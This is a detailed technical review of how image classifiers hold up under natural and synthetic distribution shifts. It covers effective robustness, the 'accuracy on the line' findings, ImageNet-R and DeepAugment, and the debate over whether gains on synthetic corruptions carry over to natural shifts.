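| Instagram pictures added | 81.2% | 54.0% | +1.35 |

The augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, but raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by less than one point. Adding stylized images moved the network slightly above the line but also lowered its ImageNet accuracy, so it did no better on ImageNetV2 than the ordinary network.

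The network trained on blurred images is an extreme example of why relative robustness matters. Its effective robustness is among the highest in the table, but it can't have scored much above 33% on ImageNetV2, because the baseline accuracy on that test set is always below a model's ImageNet accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 63%.

Adversarial training had a similar effect on the video tests. On one test that requires correct answers on neighbouring frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness. They were less accurate than ordinary networks on the frames, but their accuracy fell less when neighbouring frames also had to be classified correctly.

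There were exceptions on single frames from YTBB-Robust, one of the video collections, where training on JPEG-compressed images gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of +5.4 and a relative robustness of +6.3. This may be because compressed images resemble frames from online video, but training on greyscale images also helped, which is harder to explain. Neither technique helped consistently on the other natural test sets. The baseline was also least reliable for the YTBB-Robust frames (*r*² = 0.83), partly because their categories match ImageNet's poorly.

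### The effect of more training data

Training on more data was the only approach that increased effective robustness on several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about +1.5, and EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million Google images, had +1.1. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had −0.23, and networks trained on the full ImageNet collection ranged from −1.35 to +2.09. Taori and colleagues suggested that the diversity or quality of the labels might matter along with the number of images.

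These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the baseline predicted a drop of 8.6. Some standard models are about as far from the baseline. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network trained without extra data, had an effective robustness of +1.01, so EfficientNet-L2's +1.1 could be ordinary scatter. The evidence that pretraining on Instagram pictures improves robustness is better, because all four ResNeXt networks pretrained on them in the same way were between +1.26 and +1.59.

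Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, from half of the images down to one thirty-second, and on subsets of 500, 250 and 125 categories. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues gave two possible reasons why datasets larger than ImageNet helped when larger subsets of ImageNet did not. One is that a random subset contains the same kinds of pictures as the whole, whereas Instagram images add new kinds. The other is that extra data may help only when accuracy on the original distribution is already close to its limit, and networks trained on the subsets would not have come that close.

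ImageNet is also less clearly the right in-distribution test for models trained on images from outside it, so later researchers used several in-distribution test sets for models trained on web-scale data.

### Synthetic tests as a guide to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues then asked whether effective robustness on altered images predicts effective robustness on unaltered ones. If it did, researchers could avoid the expense of collecting new photographs. Among the nonstandard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness was only 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.26.

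The correlations were stronger for video. Robustness to corruptions correlated with effective robustness on single frames at 0.61 for one collection and 0.52 for the other. Robustness to adversarial attacks correlated with performance on neighbouring frames at 0.84 and 0.70, which is plausible because both tests involve small changes to a picture. The conclusion that synthetic robustness is at most a weak guide to natural robustness therefore holds for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but is too strong for the video tests.

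Another, simpler reason for the low correlation on ImageNetV2 is that effective robustness hardly varied there. Nearly all the models scored between −1.4 and +2.1, and some of that variation is noise, so nothing could correlate with it strongly. The low correlation is still good evidence that robustness to corruptions did not bring robustness on ImageNetV2, but it is weaker evidence about natural shifts on which some technique does make a large difference. ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions published the same year, proved to be such a shift.

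Performance on some single corruptions correlated more strongly with effective robustness than average performance across all corruptions did. For brightness changes, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.56. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28, so training on this corruption did not produce the robustness associated with good performance on it in other models.

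### Why the accuracies form a line

Effective robustness depends on a baseline, and it is rather surprising that a simple one exists. The usual theory of distribution shift only limits the gap between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its shifted accuracy, so two models with the same ImageNet accuracy could have very different shifted accuracies.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines outside ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by its most similar training pictures. They plotted the models' accuracies on a probit scale, which applies the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and closely resembles the logit scale. A line accounted for at least 99% of the variation on four new test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories,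 and 98% on satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it less of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

The fit was worse for wild animals photographed by automatic cameras in new places. There, in-distribution accuracy accounted for 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among networks trained from scratch.

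To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case with two equally common categories. Each picture is a list of *d* numbers. In one category the lists scatter around an average ***μ***, and in the other around −***μ***, with the same standard deviation *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by a list of weights ***θ***, adds them up and answers according to the sign of the sum. For a picture from the first category, the sum follows a normal distribution with mean ***θ***·***μ*** and standard deviation *σ*‖***θ***‖, where ‖***θ***‖ is the length of ***θ***. The classifier is right whenever the sum is positive, which happens with probability

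accuracy = Φ(***θ***·***μ*** / (*σ*‖***θ***‖))

The other category gives the same result by symmetry. Now suppose that the shift multiplies the averages by *α* and the standard deviation by *γ*. The fraction inside Φ then changes by the factor *α*/*γ*, whatever the weights are. Applying the inverse of Φ to both accuracies gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

This is a straight line on the probit scale, and every linear classifier lies on it. A factor of 0.7 could mean that the two categories have moved closer together while the noise has stayed the same. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, so its accuracy falls to Φ(0.90), or about 81.5%. A classifier with 80% accuracy falls to about 72.2%.

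The accuracy gap is a poor measure of robustness in this example. It is about 3 points for a classifier with 60% accuracy, 7.8 points at 80%, 8.5 at 90% and 4 at 99%. A researcher who compared gaps would conclude that robustness falls and then rises as accuracy increases, even though the classifiers all follow the same rule and have an effective robustness of zero.

A real shift would also move the averages in some new direction. Miller and colleagues included this by adding a step of length *b* in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the step barely affects the sum. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, a classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

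(*b* / (*γσ*)) × √(2 ln(2/*δ*) / *d*)

This shrinks as the number of dimensions *d* grows. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but in a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method also followed the line.

The formula cannot fully explain the ImageNet results. It maps 50% to 50%, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero and stays zero after multiplication, whereas the ImageNetV2 line maps 50% to about 35%. Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty can produce such an offset, because it allows the new pictures to be harder on average. Miller and colleagues did not claim that their model describes photographs.

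A good fit on the probit scale is not strong evidence for either model. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) fitted the ImageNetV2 results with two straight line segments in ordinary percentages, and the fit was almost exactly as good (*r*² = 0.997). They attributed the trend to similarity between models. If models make many of the same errors, and the chance of certain combinations of errors changes little under the shift, then their accuracies must lie close to a line. This explanation doesn't require normal distributions, but it leaves open why the models are so similar.

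### Testing the explanation with noise

The simple model predicts when the line should fail. Its derivation assumes that the shift rescales the noise by the same factor in every direction. If the original pictures instead vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, the noise matters most where there was little variation before. Two classifiers that were equally accurate on the original pictures may then differ in accuracy on the shifted ones, depending on which directions they rely on.

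In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and fine detail accounts for little of the variation between pictures. Miller and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures. The line relating models' accuracy on the original pictures to their accuracy on the noisy ones accounted for 44% of the variation between models when the noise was equal in every direction, and 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the pictures.

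This is good evidence for that part of the account, because the model's prediction came before the researchers built the second test. It may also help explain why techniques that work on synthetic shifts often fail on natural ones. If ordinary noise breaks the link between the two accuracies, a training technique can improve accuracy on noisy images without improving it on clean ones. When a shift preserves the link, a technique can gain much less this way.

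The derivation also assumes that nothing in the training depended on the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data can violate it if the data contain examples of the shift. In the experiments, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 test sets and on satellite images, but the networks stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues guessed that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

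They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. The training of these networks did not favour the old test set over the new one. Their accuracy gap between the two sets was smaller than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they were still less accurate on the new pictures. The drop therefore seems to come partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the new pictures being harder for current methods.

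### Equal accuracy, different robustness

In-distribution accuracy barely predicts shifted accuracy on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue images. The shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, Miller and colleagues found shifted accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The differences remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the randomness of training alone does not explain them. Strong data augmentation reduced the differences considerably.

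The training data and the usual test do not determine which of several equally accurate models a training procedure will produce, and these models may behave differently on other data. Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*, a term associated with a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. For example, one tissue classifier might rely on the shapes of cells and another on the exact colour of a stain, and both would work in the hospitals that supplied the training data. On a plot of accuracy under shift against in-distribution accuracy, such models form a vertical line, so a baseline fitted through them would be of little use for predicting how any one of them performs under shift.

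Miller and colleagues suspected that similar images caused some of the scatter on Camelyon17. Many of the tissue images come from the same slide, so a test set with tens of thousands of images may contain far fewer independent examples. When they simulated this with a CIFAR-10 test set made of many altered copies of a few pictures, accuracy under shift became much more variable. Some of the scatter on Camelyon17 may therefore come from the test set itself.

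### When better models do worse

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can also have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues reported such inverse correlations on several real datasets, though earlier studies had almost never found them. Where they occur, the common practice of choosing the model with the best validation score will tend to select one that performs poorly on the shifted data.

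Wrong training labels are one possible reason why networks that are more accurate on data like their training set can be less accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment on coloured handwritten digits, in which the colour usually matched the digit. The shifted test digits had a weaker link between colour and digit and no wrong labels. When the training set included wrong labels and the networks trained until they fitted all of them, the networks that were more accurate on the original kind of data did worse on the shifted digits. When the labels were correct, or training stopped before the networks had memorized the wrong ones, the more accurate networks also did better on the shifted digits, as is usual.

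To memorize a wrong label, a network must use something other than the digit's shape, so memorizing presumably makes it more sensitive to irrelevant features. The same paper finds a downward trend on satellite images, where Miller and colleagues had found an upward one. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the labels and training as well as the images.

Shortcuts can also make the relationship between accuracies nonlinear. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracy on different groups of examples within a dataset. The relationship was linear on the probit scale when the data had no misleading cues, but stayed curved when it did. In the curved case, effective robustness computed from a linear baseline would partly measure the error in that baseline.

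### Failures hidden in the average

A linear trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on a shifted test set may also hide examples on which better models do worse. Suppose the shifted test set has 900 ordinary pictures and 100 with misleading backgrounds. One model gets 70% of the ordinary pictures and 60% of the misleading ones right, and a second, with higher ImageNet accuracy, gets 80% and 40%. Overall accuracy rises from 69% to 76%, but accuracy on the misleading pictures falls by 20 points.

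Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such pictures in widely used test sets. An article from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes the method. Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for examples in the new setting that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy tended to get wrong. The team excluded the examples that models misclassified most often, because those might simply be hard rather than affected by a shortcut. The remaining examples formed groups with a recognizable theme, and within these groups the usual relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy did not hold.

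A search through thousands of images will always find some on which better models do worse by chance. The common themes among the selected images are evidence against pure chance, since random errors should not form meaningful groups. But because the images were selected for better models doing worse on them, they cannot be used to estimate how often a deployed model would meet similar ones.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many test sets show an upward line because their shifts do not make shortcuts harmful. For example, a classifier can still use grass to recognize cows if cows stand on grass in both the old and the new photographs. On this view, an upward line on such a test set is not evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

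This seems right for ImageNetV2, whose builders tried to reproduce the original photographs, including their familiar backgrounds. It is less convincing as a reason to reject every test set that shows a line. Xiao and colleagues changed a shortcut directly by swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, and the more accurate networks lost less accuracy. A rule that accepted only test sets without a line would make it impossible to discover that better models rely less on a shortcut. Test sets are useful when they match the shifts a model will encounter in use, and some of those test sets will show a line.

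### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

Someone who deploys a model usually has pictures from the new setting but no labels for them, so they cannot check whether accuracy there still follows the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring agreement, the share of pictures on which two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. If agreement between pairs of models on the new pictures is a linear function of their agreement on the old ones, accuracy should follow a line with about the same slope and offset. That line can then be used to estimate a model's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the old ones.

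*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting shifted accuracy, including one based on agreement, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier evaluations had mostly used corruptions, so the methods had looked more reliable than they were. For now, anyone who needs to know a model's accuracy in a new setting should label a sample of pictures from it.

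### Two meanings of effective robustness

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines "effective robustness" as accuracy under distribution shift divided by in-distribution accuracy, and notes that Taori and colleagues use the term differently, which affects one of the results. The paper studies vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate attention, the amount of information each patch should take from every other. Earlier work had found that a network trained to copy the attention of a pretrained one was nearly as accurate as a fine-tuned network but less robust.

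Across fifteen training runs, Ponnock found that the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. When Ponnock measured robustness against a fitted baseline instead, the trend was negative. This can happen because the ratio tends to rise with accuracy even for models that stay on the baseline. For any model on the ImageNetV2 line, the ratio (with accuracy in percent) is

1.11 − 20.2 / ImageNet accuracy

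which gives 0.77 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.86 at 80%. A network that simply becomes more accurate during training can therefore have a rising ratio while its effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, stays at zero or falls.

Ponnock's main result does not depend on how robustness is defined. In two of three cases, the disadvantage of the networks that copied attention shrank below a preset threshold when they completed their full training schedule. Comparisons between networks with equal in-distribution accuracy gave the same result, and at equal accuracy the ratio, the accuracy gap and effective robustness all rank models in the same order.

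## New test sets and the four-method comparison, 2020 to 2021

Taori and colleagues had found that techniques which made networks robust to altered images barely helped on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed that this was true in general. They built four new test sets from unaltered pictures and found that data augmentation greatly reduced errors on artworks and somewhat reduced them on blurry photographs. It did very little for photographs of shops in another country, or of clothes at a different size or from a different angle. The two groups' results agreed fairly well, and they mostly disagreed about how to interpret them.

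### Seven hypotheses

Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a dissertation, revisits these experiments and lists seven hypotheses that researchers held at the time. Basart was also one of the authors of the 2020 paper. Four of the hypotheses name a method that should make a network more robust:

- making the network larger
- adding self-attention, which here means extra modules that help a network relate distant parts of a picture
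- training with diverse data augmentation
- pretraining on a larger and more varied dataset

The other three are about robustness itself:

- texture bias makes convolutional networks less robust
- in-distribution accuracy alone determines robustness to natural shifts
- techniques based on synthetic changes do not help with natural shifts

Basart attributes the last two to Taori and colleagues, but their final paper claims less. It describes robustness techniques as "often (but not always) ineffective" on the natural shifts they tested, and it reports that extra training data sometimes helped by more than ImageNet accuracy would predict. In July 2020, their abstract reported "little to no transfer" of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. By September, they had softened this to "often little to no transfer", which a single good counterexample would no longer refute.

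### The four test sets

ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) has 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, in forms such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students then removed any with wrong or multiple labels. The team also included line drawings from an earlier collection, ImageNet-Sketch. They preferred categories with plenty of renditions, such as strawberries rather than radiators, and avoided making people distinguish between renditions of very similar categories, such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers.

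StreetView StoreFronts contains shop fronts that a detection program cut out of Google Street View images. Each has one of 20 labels, such as bakery or pharmacy, based on the Google Maps listing of the business. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico and were taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Four test sets, each with about 10,000 images, differ from the training set in only one condition. Two contain images from earlier years (2018 and 2017), one contains images from an older camera, and one contains images from France.

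DeepFashion Remixed rearranges an existing collection of clothing photographs. In the 48,000 training photographs, the clothes are medium-sized in the picture, moderately hidden, seen from the side or back, and not zoomed in. Each of eight test sets changes one of these attributes, for example by showing the clothes smaller, more hidden, or not worn.

Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 Flickr photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. The team found them by searching for the category names with the word "blurry" added, to learn whether the simulated blurs in ImageNet-C are a fair substitute for real blur.

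The shop and clothing sets come with their own training images, so they test whether a training method works in general, not how well existing ImageNet classifiers do. Hendrycks and colleagues also designed them to leave texture unchanged. A method that works only by reducing texture bias should therefore help with the artworks in ImageNet-R but not with the shops or the clothes. The team did not measure human accuracy on any of the four sets, so nobody knows how much of each accuracy gap a better network could close.

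### DeepAugment and AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced an augmentation method, DeepAugment. It uses image-to-image networks, which take in a picture and return a picture. The team chose two, one that compresses and reconstructs images and one that increases their resolution. Normally the output of either network looks much like the input. DeepAugment damages the network first:

1. It changes the network's internal parameters at random, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
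2. It passes a training picture through the damaged network and disturbs the signals between layers in similar ways.
3. It saves the distorted picture that comes out, with the original label.

The published code draws new parameter changes for about one picture in twenty. Each of the two networks produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on the originals and both copies.

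AugMix, an earlier method, randomly chains simple operations, such as shifting the picture, reducing the number of colour levels or inverting the brightest pixels. Neither method uses any of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

The image-to-image networks do not have to be trained. In a variant called Noise2Net, the team replaced them with small networks with random, untrained parameters. A ResNet-50 trained this way made errors on 57.6% of ImageNet-R, compared with 57.8% for ordinary DeepAugment. Using all three sources of distortion lowered the error to 56.0%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of the distortions, which fits the suspicion that stylized training images help because their surfaces vary.

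### Artworks and blurry photographs

The table gives error rates in percent. All the networks except the last are versions of ResNet-50. The first column covers ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 categories as ImageNet-R, and the simulated blur figures are averages over ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
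| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Self-attention added | 7.0 | 63.2 | 62 | 56.5 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 74 | 71.6 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Stylized images added | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
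| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points but barely changed the error on ordinary pictures, so the gain cannot have come from better classification in general. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points.

The adversarially trained network has the smallest accuracy gap, 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50, but it makes the most errors on both sets.

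Every technique that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blurry photographs, and the networks came out in a similar order. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real corruptions. But DeepAugment and AugMix together removed 20 points of error on simulated blur and only 7 on real blur, so relying on ImageNet-C would have overestimated the benefit nearly threefold. Because there were only 1,000 photographs, the smallest gains in the last column, about 2 points, could be due to chance.

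### Shops and clothes

The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of the shops in the original test set. The error rate was 28.6% with the older camera, 28.3% on images from 2018 and 27.7% on images from 2017, so the camera and year made little difference. It rose to 56.7% on shops in France. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in building architecture and shop design, and signs in French may also have contributed.

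No augmentation helped much. AugMix did best, with an error of 55.4% in France, but it also made slightly fewer errors on unshifted images. DeepAugment raised the error to 30.5% on unshifted images and 59.1% in France. The team could test only augmentations on this set because they had to delete each copy of the data after 30 days.

On the clothing photographs, the measure is mean average precision. For each of 13 types of garment, the network ranks the photographs by its confidence score for that garment, and the result is high if the photographs that contain it come first. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on the original test set and an average of 55.1 on the eight shifted ones, a loss of 22.5 points. The other eight networks in the comparison lost between 22.1 and 23.4 points. Some scored higher on the shifted sets, but only because they had also improved on the original one. Erasing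 random rectangles from the training pictures imitates objects blocking the view, yet it helped less with heavily hidden clothes than stylized images did.

In one apparent exception, pretraining on the full ImageNet collection raised the score on clothes that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 63.0. But when Basart repeated the experiment with a different division of the photographs and a larger network, ResNet-101, the same pretraining lowered the score from 60.7 to 59.2. The earlier gain may therefore have resulted from how the team happened to divide the data.

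The clothing test may also not isolate its attributes as well as intended. Clothes should be easier to recognize when less of them is hidden, but the ordinary network's score fell from 77.6 to 51.5 in that case. Medium zoom also hurt much more than large zoom. Something else must have changed along with the chosen attribute, perhaps the mix of garments. The methods can still be compared because they were all tested on the same photographs, but the 22.5-point loss is hard to interpret.

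### Which methods helped where

Hendrycks and colleagues summarized their results in a table they called highly simplified. In it, "No" means either that they found no evidence that the method helped or that they found evidence that it did not, and a dash means they did not test it.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothes | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
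| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| Diverse augmentation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |

None of the methods helped with every shift. Basart concluded that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a network determines how well it performs under every natural shift. On this view, asking whether a network is robust is too vague, because it can be robust to a change in the style of images but not to a change in the country where they were taken.

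Basart considered the texture-bias hypothesis the best supported of the three about robustness itself. In-distribution accuracy strongly predicted shifted accuracy but did not determine it, although the clothing results fitted well with the hypothesis that it did. Results on ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs clearly contradicted the claim that synthetic techniques never help with natural shifts.

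The texture hypothesis predicts the overall pattern, since augmentation helped only where surfaces changed. But these experiments didn't measure whether augmentation made the networks less dependent on texture. It might instead have helped by making the training pictures look more like the test pictures. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found evidence for this kind of explanation on corrupted images. Mintun developed a measure of how similar an augmentation is to a corruption, and networks did better when the two were more similar. When Mintun chose new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C, recent augmentation methods helped much less. So an augmentation may help because it resembles the corruptions in a test, even if it uses none of them.

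Basart recommended testing ImageNet models at least on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. This minimum is rather narrow. Diverse augmentation methods did well on both, so a researcher who tested on only those two would not have discovered that the same methods failed on images of shops and clothes.

### The reply from Taori and colleagues

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own comparison and largely confirmed the result. ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than expected from its ImageNet accuracy, a margin called effective robustness. The larger ResNeXt-101 reached 11.2 points. However, the same networks had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

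They also found larger gains from other techniques. Some networks trained on more data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but others trained on the full ImageNet collection or on 100 million Flickr images had close to zero or less. The result for the full ImageNet collection agrees with the small benefit Hendrycks and colleagues had found from it.

Adversarial training looked much better than in the earlier table. A network that combined it with layers for removing noise had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same network without these changes, although it was less accurate on ImageNet. AdvProp, which also trains on adversarial images, had the highest ImageNet-R accuracy, 57.8%, of any network trained without extra data. The best DeepAugment network got 52.1%, but AdvProp's underlying architecture was already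 more accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested only one adversarially trained network, which misclassified a quarter of the ordinary pictures, so their poor result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

In the reply, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.35) with effective robustness on ImageNet-R across all the networks with some robustness technique or extra data. Taori and colleagues took this as further evidence that synthetic robustness does not generally carry over. But the correlation was 0.76 among networks with techniques other than adversarial training or extra data, a group that includes most of the augmentation methods. ImageNet-C was therefore a fairly good guide to performance on artworks for a researcher choosing between augmentations.

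### Pretraining on Instagram

The strongest network on ImageNet-R had been pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. The next table compares three versions of the same ResNeXt-101. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Training of ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 | 89.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 47.9 | 88.5 | 44.5 |
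| Pretrained on Instagram | 24.2 | 54.6 | 51.7 |

Hendrycks and colleagues claim in their abstract that DeepAugment outperforms models pretrained on 1,000 times as much labelled data. This is true on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-R the network pretrained on Instagram images made about half as many errors as the augmented network.

They did not count this as support for pretraining, because the Instagram pictures may have included so many renditions that ImageNet-R was hardly a shift for this network. Taori and colleagues agreed that this was a problem and asked the researchers who had trained the network for more information about the pictures. In the meantime, they said, the result might show the gain from training on many renditions, the gain from training on web pictures with hardly any renditions, or something in between.

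The results on ImageNet-A suggest that exposure to renditions does not fully explain the Instagram network's advantage. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs, so familiarity with cartoons should help little, yet the Instagram network's error was 35 points lower than the ordinary network's. This test is also imperfect, because small improvements on other photographs can bring very large ones on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-R evidence against pretraining is also weaker than the "No" in the summary table implies, because it comes from pretraining with the full ImageNet collection, which excludes art just as the smaller set does.

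### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups found that DeepAugment and AugMix gain about ten points on ImageNet-R and that training on more ImageNet pictures adds almost nothing. They drew different conclusions partly because they emphasized different test sets. Taori and colleagues generalized from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the video frames, where augmentation had mostly failed, and treated ImageNet-R as one more case. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs as a "resounding validation" of synthetic tests.

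The two successes refute the claim that synthetic gains never carry over. But "resounding validation" is too strong given their own results on shops. Of the networks they tested on shops, the one trained with DeepAugment had the best score on ImageNet-C, yet it made more errors than the network trained without augmentation in every shop test, including the one in France.

The choice of measure matters for larger networks. ResNet-152 had an error rate 5.2 points lower than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and a smaller accuracy gap, so Hendrycks and colleagues count size as a method that improves robustness. Taori and colleagues would not dispute these results, but would attribute the gain to ResNet-152's higher accuracy on ImageNet. The choice makes hardly any difference for DeepAugment and AugMix because they barely change ImageNet accuracy. With them, ResNet-50 gained 10.7 points by one measure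 and 10.2 by the other.

It is also debatable whether artworks and real blur can represent other natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the blurry photographs by searching for a defect that ImageNet-C already simulates. The photographs are good evidence that simulated blur resembles real blur, but much weaker evidence about changes that nobody has thought to simulate. The same applies to a lesser extent to artworks, because augmentation can imitate unusual colours and surfaces like theirs, whereas no augmentation in the comparison imitated geographic differences such as those between Californian and French bakeries.

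### Choosing better corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* whether a different selection of corruptions would predict natural robustness better than ImageNet-C. They started with 40 corruptions and measured the overlap between each pair, meaning how much training on one also protects against the other.

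Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be a network's accuracy on pictures with corruption 1 or 2, divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. Take three networks with the same architecture: *m*₀ trained on clean pictures only, *m*₁ trained with corruption 1, and *m*₂ trained with corruption 2. The overlap is

½ × [(*R*₂(*m*₁) − *R*₂(*m*₀)) / (*R*₂(*m*₂) − *R*₂(*m*₀)) + (*R*₁(*m*₂) − *R*₁(*m*₀)) / (*R*₁(*m*₁) − *R*₁(*m*₀))]

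or zero if this is negative. Suppose that the clean network keeps 40% of its accuracy under corruption 2, that training on corruption 2 raises this to 70%, and that training on corruption 1 raises it to 55%. Training on the other corruption then brings half of the possible benefit, so the first fraction is 0.5. If the second fraction is 0.2, the overlap is 0.35.

A clustering program sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups by their patterns of overlap. Five are easy to interpret: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, and colour. The sixth is a mixture. Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of test sets from these groups and compared how much accuracy 21 networks lost on them with how much they lost on five natural test sets. The table gives average correlations.

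| Synthetic test | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 groups | 0.667 | 0.635 | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.668 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.751 | 0.716 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.796 | 0.785 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.642 | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.702 |

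Covering more groups, using more corruptions and balancing the groups all improved the prediction. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions so that some groups had many more members than others, the mean correlation for sets of 12 fell from 0.740 to 0.680. These are sensible rules for building a synthetic test, but the improvement over ImageNet-C is modest, and the study used only 21 networks, so a different selection of networks might change the order. Laugros and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet-C remained the better predictor for ImageNetV2.

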